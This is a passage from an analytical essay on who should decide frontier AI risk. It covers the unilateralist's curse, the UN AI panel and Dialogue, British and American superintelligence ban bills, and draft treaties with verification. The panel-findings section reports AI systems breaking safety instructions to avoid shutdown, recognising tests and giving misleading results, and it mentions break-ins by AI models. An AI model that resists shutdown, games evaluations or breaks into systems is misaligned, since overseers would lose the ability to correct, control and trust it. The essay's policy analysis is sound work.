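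Häggström's idea is more practical for general limits than for individual releases. Voters could hardly study dozens of new models, but they could choose between parties with different policies on how much danger a developer may create. Their governments could then negotiate a common minimum standard. This would give far more people a say than a decision by one company does, although not everyone at risk would have a vote, and people in undemocratic countries would have little influence over their negotiators.

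### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why good intentions are not enough when several people can each take the same action alone. Their argument applies to a company that might claim it does not need outside consent if it is careful and means well.

Suppose that five developers could each release a similar model, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each judges honestly and independently but has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing it. The chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. For *N* developers, each with a chance *p* of making the mistake, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The most optimistic developer in effect decides for everyone, even though none of them is selfish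 or biased.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat was in a similar position in 1939, when he realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion. At first he told nobody. After war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

AI developers have often reasoned in the same way. According to Häggström, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each new company may have been more careful than its rivals, but it was also another developer that could make the mistake.

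Bostrom and colleagues suggest that those able to act should hold a majority vote and accept the result. In the example with five developers, a wrong release would then require at least three of them to be mistaken, which has a chance of less than 1%. The real improvement would be smaller, because AI companies read the same research and face the same commercial pressure, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

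A vote among developers would also exclude anyone who had decided not to build a frontier model because it seemed too dangerous. The developers might approve something that nearly everyone else opposed. Bostrom and colleagues mention including everyone affected as a possible remedy, but do not settle whether it would be better. Leaving the matter to national laws would not help much either, because the country with the most favourable view of a project would be the most likely to allow it.

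Voluntary restraint has worked before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines the next year. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, Amodei's main rivals quickly supported his call for slower AI development, but other AI executives were less supportive. One capable company that refuses to slow down could undo the others' restraint.

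Lone dissenters have also done much good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures. The example is also a weak defence of releasing a dangerous model, because a country can recover from a damaging leak but not from extinction.

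### Whether voters would choose safety

Democratic control would reduce the danger only if voters and their representatives used it well. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an oppressive society from which humanity could never recover. They use a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to. Such people would very much want earlier generations to have avoided extinction, so they would have some reason not to insist on democracy if another system might be safer.

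Porter and Gibbons identify three weaknesses in democratic decisions. Learning about politics takes effort and a single vote rarely matters, so most voters remain ignorant. Voters also have little reason to correct their own biases, and may lose friends if they do. Politicians prefer policies whose benefits will be visible before the next election.

They want societies to be free to try alternatives such as giving better-informed people more influence or choosing officials by lot, as long as these keep the other basic liberties. They do not recommend dictatorship or claim to know which system would be safest, and they accept that other considerations might still justify requiring democracy.

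Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for making judgements about existential risk more democratic. Everyone has a stake in humanity's future, so a small group should not choose it for the rest. Groups with varied ways of thinking also tend to solve hard problems better than uniform ones, even when their individual members are less accurate. And voters are unlikely to tolerate a policy that could kill many of them. This last reason matters because governments may use the fear of catastrophe to justify emergency powers. The American president, for example, gained sole power to launch the country's nuclear weapons because of the threat of nuclear war.

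They support the third reason with evidence that democracies prevent famines and make wars less likely, and that the public is reluctant to use nuclear weapons. This is encouraging, but people can see a famine coming more easily than an AI system escaping its developer's control. Porter and Gibbons point out that nobody has comparable evidence about extinction, because nobody would survive to compare how different governments had handled it.

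Part of the disagreement comes from different ideas of democracy. Porter and Gibbons define it as any system in which everyone has an equal vote, and their main objections concern voters' knowledge and politicians' incentives. Cremer and Kemp want people to deliberate as well as vote. A group of citizens chosen by lot, with time to study a question and hear from experts, might satisfy both pairs.

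Voters' short-term thinking is also a weaker objection to democratic control of AI than to democratic control of some other dangers. A large asteroid might not threaten Earth for millions of years, but Hubinger's estimate covers only the next ten years, and most of today's voters expect to live that long. Their lack of technical knowledge is a stronger objection, since Porter and Gibbons give AI as an example of a risk that people cannot properly understand without it.

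Neither paper provides a good reason to leave the decision with the companies. Executives know more about their models than voters do, but they have short-term incentives of their own. Nolan reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion. A better arrangement would have independent experts estimate the risk and elected legislatures decide how much to allow. Legislators would still have to choose which experts to believe, and any one country's legislature would still accept some risk on behalf of people who had not elected it.

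## The United Nations panel and dialogue on AI

A national legislature that sets limits on frontier AI does not represent most of the people the technology may endanger. The United Nations, with 193 member states, includes nearly all of them. In August 2025, its General Assembly created two bodies on AI, neither of which can make binding rules. One is a scientific panel that assesses the evidence, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss how to respond.

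### What the two bodies may do

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to set up the panel and the dialogue. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created them and set out their powers.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. They came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to IT-Online. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended them, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The United States and China have two members each. India has one, and so does Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 47,000 people.

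The panel publishes a yearly report and shorter briefs on particular subjects. It may describe the evidence but may not recommend policies.

The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups can take part. Its co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

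The panel and the Dialogue cannot demand answers from OpenAI, as the EU's AI Office can, or fine the company for breaking its own safety framework, as California can. Both must also avoid military AI, so the panel has not examined autonomous weapons. The restriction may also make it hard for them to discuss fears about foreign military intelligence, which were part of the basis for the June order that cut off Fable 5.

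### The vote on the panel's members

The Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote. The United States could have requested one, as it did that morning for a resolution on another subject, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The United States had changed its position by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the panel's members. Its delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

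The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention. Many American allies, including the EU countries, Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea, welcomed the panel.

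The American delegate said she was objecting "with sovereignty in mind", appealing to the same right of self-government that Augusta Township's voters used. This is a weak argument against a panel that cannot even recommend a policy and so takes no decision away from Congress. American officials may fear that the panel's findings will lead to a body with real powers, and the objection would be stronger against such a body. Even then, other countries also have a right to self-government, and models built by American companies can affect them.

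### What the panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. It warned that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing the risks, and that this gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

AI could help unskilled people do serious harm. The panel found that AI is reducing the expertise needed to make and release engineered organisms, but that scientists poorly understand how likely this is to lead to a deliberate pandemic.

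The panel is firmer about loss of control. It says that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems, and that there is no scientific guarantee an AI agent will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests and giving misleading results. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became public later that month.

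The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. According to the United Nations (2026), he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement gives no probability, so it is compatible with both Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and a much lower one.

The report's main advantage over Hubinger's estimate is that many people support it. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, and include nationals of the United States, China, Russia and Iran. They broadly agreed on the findings, though no member had to endorse every point. A government that distrusts American companies has less reason to dismiss this report than a warning from one of their employees.

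The panel also says most countries can do little with such a warning. Most lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and even government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. By a UN trade agency's count, 118 countries take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The panel adds that governments face an "evidence dilemma", because by the time they have clear evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act. Häggström wanted well-informed voters to give democratic consent to advanced AI, which will be hard to achieve if their own governments are poorly informed.

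### The Geneva meeting

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had warned against reducing the meeting to two days of scripted national statements. Five-minute speeches from every delegation would have taken more than 13 hours. The programme included thematic discussions but also gave governments plenary time to present their national priorities, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

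The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement:

- AI holds great promise for development, but countries must weigh it against the risks.
- Countries need help to overcome gaps in computing power, data and skills.
- Human rights matter throughout the life of an AI system, especially the protection of children.
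- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Safety was one of the meeting's themes, and the panel presented its report there. But none of these four points mentions catastrophic harm or proposes a limit on what developers may build. They are broad enough for almost any government to accept, including one that intends to do nothing about frontier models.

### What governments asked for

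Before the meeting, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. IT-Online reports that only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning help with things like computing power and skills. Most other groups put safety first.

This is only weak evidence that governments care less about safety than their people do. The other groups were organisations and individuals who chose to write to the UN about AI, and they may worry about it more than their neighbours do. About 2.2 billion people are still offline, and a government that asks for better connections and training may be representing them well.

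Capacity-building can also make people safer. The panel found that machine translation into Tigrinya, which has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". AI models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data. A country needs its own experts to find such faults, and would also need them to judge a developer's claims about a dangerous model.

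Still, the submissions show that a government may not raise the danger its citizens fear most. Governments go to the UN partly to bargain for what richer countries might give them. China, which has its own frontier developers, urged the panel in February to treat capacity-building as a core issue. A Kenyan who wanted a limit on frontier models could find that her government had spent its time in Geneva asking for computing power.

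### One state, one vote

The United Nations advertised the Geneva meeting by saying that every country now has a seat at the table. Taiwan has no seat because it is not a UN member, although about 23 million people live there and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips.

Equal seats for countries also give people very unequal shares of representation. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India has 1.45 billion, yet each has one vote in the General Assembly. The shares below are calculated from the UN's population estimates for 2024.

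| Members | Votes out of 193 | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| The 97 least populous | 97, a majority | 3.4% |
| The 129 least populous | 129, two-thirds | about 9% |
| India and China | 2 | 35% |
| The seven most populous | 7 | 51% |

The 97 smallest members, enough for a majority in the Assembly, have about 280 million people between them. They are unlikely to vote together, since they include Denmark, Israel, Libya and Turkmenistan, but a majority in the Assembly can represent far less than a majority of humanity. The two-thirds requirement for what the UN Charter calls important questions does not change this much.

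Weighting votes by population instead would let seven governments outvote the other 186, much as Americans could have outvoted Germans in Stilz's imagined referendum. Equal votes for states protect small peoples from being outvoted, which matters when an international rule would intrude on national life. Equal votes are harder to defend for a risk of extinction, which threatens everyone equally, whether they live in India or Tuvalu.

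The qualified majority in the EU's Council combines the two methods. If the UN adopted the Council's 65% population threshold, India and China could together block any decision.

The Dialogue holds no votes, so an equal seat there gives only an equal chance to speak. Votes matter in the Assembly, which appoints the panel. But even a unanimous Assembly resolution on AI would only be a recommendation, which OpenAI could lawfully ignore.

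Many of the seats also belong to governments that their people did not choose. Captain Traoré's government in Burkina Faso has the same vote as an elected one. About one person in six lives in China, whose leaders do not face competitive elections. Even in a democracy, voters have little influence over what their ambassador says about AI, because they choose a government for many reasons and that government appoints the ambassador.

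A forum open only to democracies would have a better claim to speak for its members' citizens. But it would exclude China, and with it some of the developers that most need rules. It would also leave the people of Burkina Faso with nobody to speak for them. Assemblies of ordinary citizens might give people in such countries a more direct voice, if they were free to say what they thought.

### Erman and Furendal on who should set the goals

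In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, the political theorists Erman and Furendal object to judging AI governance only by its results, such as whether it prevents a catastrophe or increases productivity. That approach assumes somebody has already settled the goals, and it overlooks who did. They argue that the people affected by AI should choose the goals together and on equal terms. They also complain that companies that talk about "democratising" AI often just mean giving more people access to it.

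They think a body needs authorisation before it can decide on behalf of others. Voters can give it directly, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament. An authorised body can also delegate its authority, as when elected national governments appoint members of the European Commission.

AI companies have neither kind of authority. They influence governance through their expertise and economic power, but nobody has authorised them to decide for anyone else. Even a company that faithfully passed on the public's concerns would lack that authority. It could strengthen democratic values by being open and accountable, as long as this was more than advertising. Erman and Furendal are more hopeful about groups with moral or expert authority. The Red Cross, for example, has a mandate from governments under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how countries apply humanitarian law.

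They wrote while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, before either UN body existed. By their standard, the panel has some delegated authority because the Assembly appointed it, though some of the governments that voted had no democratic authority to delegate. The panel also needs less authority than a regulator because it only reports evidence. The Dialogue comes closer to their concern with goals, because it let governments and more than 1,000 organisations argue about what AI governance is for. But it treated states as equals, which is different from treating the people affected as equals.

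Their account is a version of the all-affected principle and shares its problems. Valentini, whose earlier work they cite for their definition of democracy, has since argued that being affected does not settle who should decide. They also concede that their ideal seems unattainable worldwide. Their account is most useful as a warning that expert regulators might reduce the risk of extinction to a level that nobody else had agreed to accept.

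### Forums without authority

Sceptics of the UN process object that the world already has many places to discuss AI, but few of them can decide anything. The panel itself lists AI summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India, along with several conferences, standards bodies, a network of national safety institutes and an industry forum. It calls these venues "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It also counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to ethics codes, and finds that people rarely measure whether the instruments work.

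The panel concludes that a continuous platform at the UN is a promising addition, though as a UN body it may be inclined to favor one. Another forum could also let governments appear active while they avoid harder choices. Ministers who had already discussed AI at the G7 summit in France could go to Geneva three weeks later and again make no commitments on frontier models.

The location of the developers is a more serious difficulty. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, told UN News that frontier developers are basically concentrated in the United States and China. According to the panel, the two countries produced 94 of the world's 107 notable AI models in 2025 and had 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters. The other 191 UN members could therefore agree on strict limits without affecting most frontier development.

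The US and Chinese governments, by contrast, could limit most of it without consulting anyone else. An agreement between them might protect a farmer in Bolivia better than anything the Dialogue has produced, although she would have no part in making it. But the two governments might also care more about keeping their lead than about her safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* suggests that no such agreement is close.

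A forum without authority can still be useful. The UN's climate panel, which also assesses evidence without prescribing policy, published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted a climate treaty two years later. But emissions kept rising for decades, and governments will have much less time to act on AI if it develops as fast as its makers expect.

The Dialogue may also help smaller countries bargain together. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs as an effort to shift attention from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings. Countries whose chips, data centres or customers give them bargaining power could use such meetings to agree on what to ask for.

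### Preparations for the second Dialogue

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country with fewer people than Monterey Park.

They have a harder task than their predecessors. The founding resolution requires them to hold talks in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutions of AI governance, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

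Even a modest agreement could give outsiders more than a speech in Geneva did. For example, governments could promise to warn one another when they learn of a dangerous AI incident. California's SB 53 does not provide for such warnings.

A promise like this would achieve little without the United States, where most such reports would originate. If the co-chairs insist on unanimity, the United States can block the text. If they go ahead without U.S. support, the agreement will not cover the companies whose incidents other countries most need to hear about.

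## Bills and treaty proposals to prohibit superintelligence

The UN's panel and Dialogue can describe the dangers of AI but cannot ban anyone from building it. Some scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to prohibit superintelligence. In September 2026, bills to do so reached the British Parliament and the US Congress, though neither is likely to become law soon.

### The October 2025 statement

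In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, according to *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of an earlier bill by Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. Other signatories included President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

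An open letter in 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to step in if the companies refused, but neither did. The 2025 statement replaced the six-month minimum with conditions that might take decades to meet or might never be met.

The condition about the public resembles Häggström's demand for democratic consent, and both leave open whose agreement counts. If most Americans accepted superintelligence and most Indians did not, it would be unclear whether the public had agreed. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus. These gaps matter little in a petition, but anyone drafting a law would have to fill them.

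### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a bill of their own. ControlAI, a campaign group, drafted the text.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost the same words from the bill that Sobel introduced. Under this definition, a hacking system that could paralyse the police might qualify even if it could do little else, while a program that beats everyone at chess would not.

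Waiting to see whether a system had such abilities would be unsafe, so most of ControlAI's draft concerns earlier steps. The Home Secretary would have to monitor computing power, though the draft sets no numerical limit. Developers would have to take precautions against making their systems better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Deliberately working on automating AI research would be a crime. That clause would have the most immediate effect, because the leading companies already use AI for part of their research.

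The maximum sentence would be life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the model destroyed. Inspectors could test a company's system without letting the company watch.

These provisions would apply only to work done at least substantially in the United Kingdom, and the draft explicitly excludes activity wholly abroad. The law would affect Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading developers, which has its headquarters in London. But Google could presumably move the forbidden work to California.

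On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also asked him to seek an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A minister had told Parliament the previous November that the government must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government nevertheless declined to support the bill, though it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

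MPs were due to debate the bill at its second reading on 13 November. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, it was unlikely to get much further without government support because bills from individual members rarely become law. Sobel presented it mainly as a way to make the government face the threat.

### The Sanders and Casar bill in the United States

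Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it three weeks later. The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed in between. As announced, the ban would cover AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, according to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill they introduced covers AI that surpasses humans in most fields, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity.

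Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The bill's scope depends largely on which humans AI is compared with. Today's best models already outperform most people at many kinds of written work, so a comparison with the average person might outlaw existing products. A comparison with the best experts in every field would prohibit much less. A criminal law with 20-year sentences should specify which comparison applies, but the sponsors' summary does not.

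The American bill would also pause work on any system whose training took at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such a model, or release one that was not already public. They could apparently keep selling existing models, but might be unable to retrain one to correct a dangerous fault. The EU uses the same threshold to require more testing and reporting.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, unlike the one in the October 2025 statement, although a later Congress could repeal it.

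The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It was still in committee in the autumn. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona who helped introduce the bill, wants the party to make it a priority from the first day. But many Democrats prefer milder rules, and overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate.

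### Requests to slow down

World leaders called for controls on AI at the United Nations in September, but not for a ban. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries declared on 21 September that humans must keep control of AI. The next day, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the presidents of France and Finland pressed for stronger controls. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

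Staff at the AI companies had already asked for something similar. By 2 August, 1,324 employees of frontier developers had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They fear that AI will soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They want the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing that process.

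The statement asks for a way to slow AI development but does not say when anyone should use it. Some signatories doubt that slowing down would help. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea.

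ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing AI development would do nothing about the danger of extinction. That is too strong if researchers could use the extra years to learn how to control superintelligent systems, but it is right if they would fail anyway, because slowing down would then only delay the same outcome. Sobel's bill and the statement both address automated AI research, but ControlAI's draft would make it a crime, while the staff want to be able to regulate its speed.

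### Why a ban in one country is not enough

If Britain banned superintelligence, a system built in California or Hangzhou would still endanger a British hospital almost as much as before. An American ban would achieve far more because most of the leading developers are American, but Chinese companies are only months behind and could continue their work.

The staff statement describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

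Suppose two countries, A and B, must each choose whether to halt or continue. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both halt. A country that halts alone does worst, because it gives up the benefits of advanced AI, still faces the danger, and may face a much more powerful rival.

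Whether A should halt depends on how far it trusts B. If A thinks B will halt with probability *p*, halting is worth 4*p* to A on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Halting is therefore better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Two governments that sincerely want to halt will both continue if each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will halt.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem more harshly, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does. The table would show a prisoner's dilemma if continuing alone were worth 5 instead of 3. A government might value it that highly if it expected to control superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. If it expected to lose control, winning the race would be worth very little. An agreement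 therefore depends partly on whether officials in Washington and Beijing believe the warnings about losing control.

### What verification would change

Inspections could make halting less risky. If A could discover early that B was cheating and restart its own programme before falling far behind, halting while B continued might be worth 1.5 to A instead of 0. A would then need to believe that B's chance of halting was above one-third, rather than above two-thirds.

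In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would gain one point by cheating on a partner that had halted, so preventing cheating would require the threat of punishment as well as early warning. If the penalty were four points, inspectors would have to catch more than a quarter of cheats for cheating to leave a country worse off on average.

Miotti argues in Persuasion that such inspections are feasible. The most advanced chips come almost entirely from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, and researchers have used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

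This is good evidence that a country would struggle to hide a huge new data centre. It is weaker evidence that anyone could tell what the computers inside were doing, since a satellite cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a service answering customers' questions. Telling them apart would take inspectors inside the building or monitoring devices on the chips. Chips also get diverted. Lau and colleagues reported allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, had helped supply restricted chips to China.

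Miotti concedes that verification may become harder. Within a few years, better algorithms and smaller, more efficient hardware could let someone build superintelligence with too little equipment to be noticed. An inspection system that works at first might therefore need to become steadily more intrusive.

### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a full draft treaty in November 2025. Leaders of the California nonprofit expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to other countries.

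Members of the treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took roughly twenty times the treaty's limit, so nobody could train a new model of that size, though people could keep using existing models. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a size that a university department could own, would have to be in a registered facility. Members would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made the treaty harder to enforce.

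The coalition's technical body would track the chips and inspect the facilities. Members would also rely on their intelligence services, since they would not be expected to trust one another.

States outside the treaty would have trouble buying AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could go beyond sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its computing facilities. ControlAI's vaguer draft would oblige the British government to seek a treaty with inspections and measures to "induce the accession of non-parties". Miotti mentions export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services.

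Refusing to sell chips to a country is much easier to justify than bombing it. A treaty binds only the states that join, but each member may normally decide what its own companies export. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that it would have produced material for weapons, the Council unanimously condemned the attack.

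The UN Security Council could authorise a strike on a data centre, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto a strike on its own territory. Attacking a nuclear-armed state might also cause the sort of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent. Threats of force would therefore be credible mainly against weaker countries, and the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would have to join willingly.

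### Whether other countries may restrain a state

International law has never fully accepted that what happens on a state's territory is its own business, an argument a government could use to defend letting a company build superintelligence. In the *Trail Smelter* case, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farmland in Washington State. It ruled in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another.

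Stilz's rule against seriously endangering outsiders leads to a similar conclusion. Miotti goes further and argues that superintelligence built anywhere would undermine the sovereignty of every nation. If he is right, a ban would take away each country's freedom to build superintelligence to protect all its other freedoms.

The *Trail Smelter* tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious harm, and the farmers could point to their damaged crops, but the harm from superintelligence is still a forecast. Outsiders cannot reasonably be told to wait for proof when the proof might be their own extinction, yet letting states act on any forecast would excuse many wars. Stronger restraints should therefore require better evidence, with much less needed for inspections and export controls than for a missile strike.

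### The right to development and the nuclear precedent

A poor country could object that a treaty prohibiting superintelligence would stop it from building the technology that richer countries had used to get ahead. It could cite the right to development, which the UN General Assembly declared in 1986 with only the United States voting against. The declaration, which is not binding, entitles every person and all peoples to take part in economic, social, cultural and political development and enjoy its results.

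This complaint is weak against a ban on superintelligence alone, because no country would keep a superintelligence of its own. It is much stronger against the cap in the draft treaty, because American and Chinese companies would still have the models they trained before the cap took effect, while a Kenyan company could not train anything comparable. Sharing access to the existing models would help, but Kenya would then depend on foreign permission, much as Fable 5's users did in June.

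The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, shows how long such a division can last. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967, and forbids all other members from acquiring them. In return, the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

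Miotti cites nuclear non-proliferation as a reason for hope, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record began 25 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, so the treaty cannot explain all of it, and the number of nuclear-armed states has since risen from five to nine. But the treaty, though unfair, probably made the world safer. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or more nuclear-armed states within about a decade.

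Sanders prefers to cite the arms talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed in 1987 to destroy all their countries' land-based missiles of certain ranges. Each country let the other's inspectors in. Their treaty is a closer model for an agreement between Washington and Beijing because both sides accepted the same limits. It also shows how such an agreement can fail, since the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

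### An authority that nobody can remove

A body that could search any data centre and call for action against any government would be very powerful. Its members might steal commercial secrets during inspections, exempt their own armies, or extend the definition of dangerous AI to whatever their rivals were building. Voters in one country could not dismiss the body's officials, and people outside the coalition would have no influence over them.

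The Security Council is an example of how such an arrangement can become permanent. Its five permanent members cannot lose their vetoes without their own agreement, because all five must ratify any change to the UN Charter. If today's AI powers founded a coalition, they could give themselves similar privileges.

Miotti wants to avoid a global regulator and proposes "a coalition of strong countries" that would ban superintelligence at home and prevent anyone else from building it. But Burkina Faso would have even less say over this coalition than over a UN agency, where it would at least have a vote.

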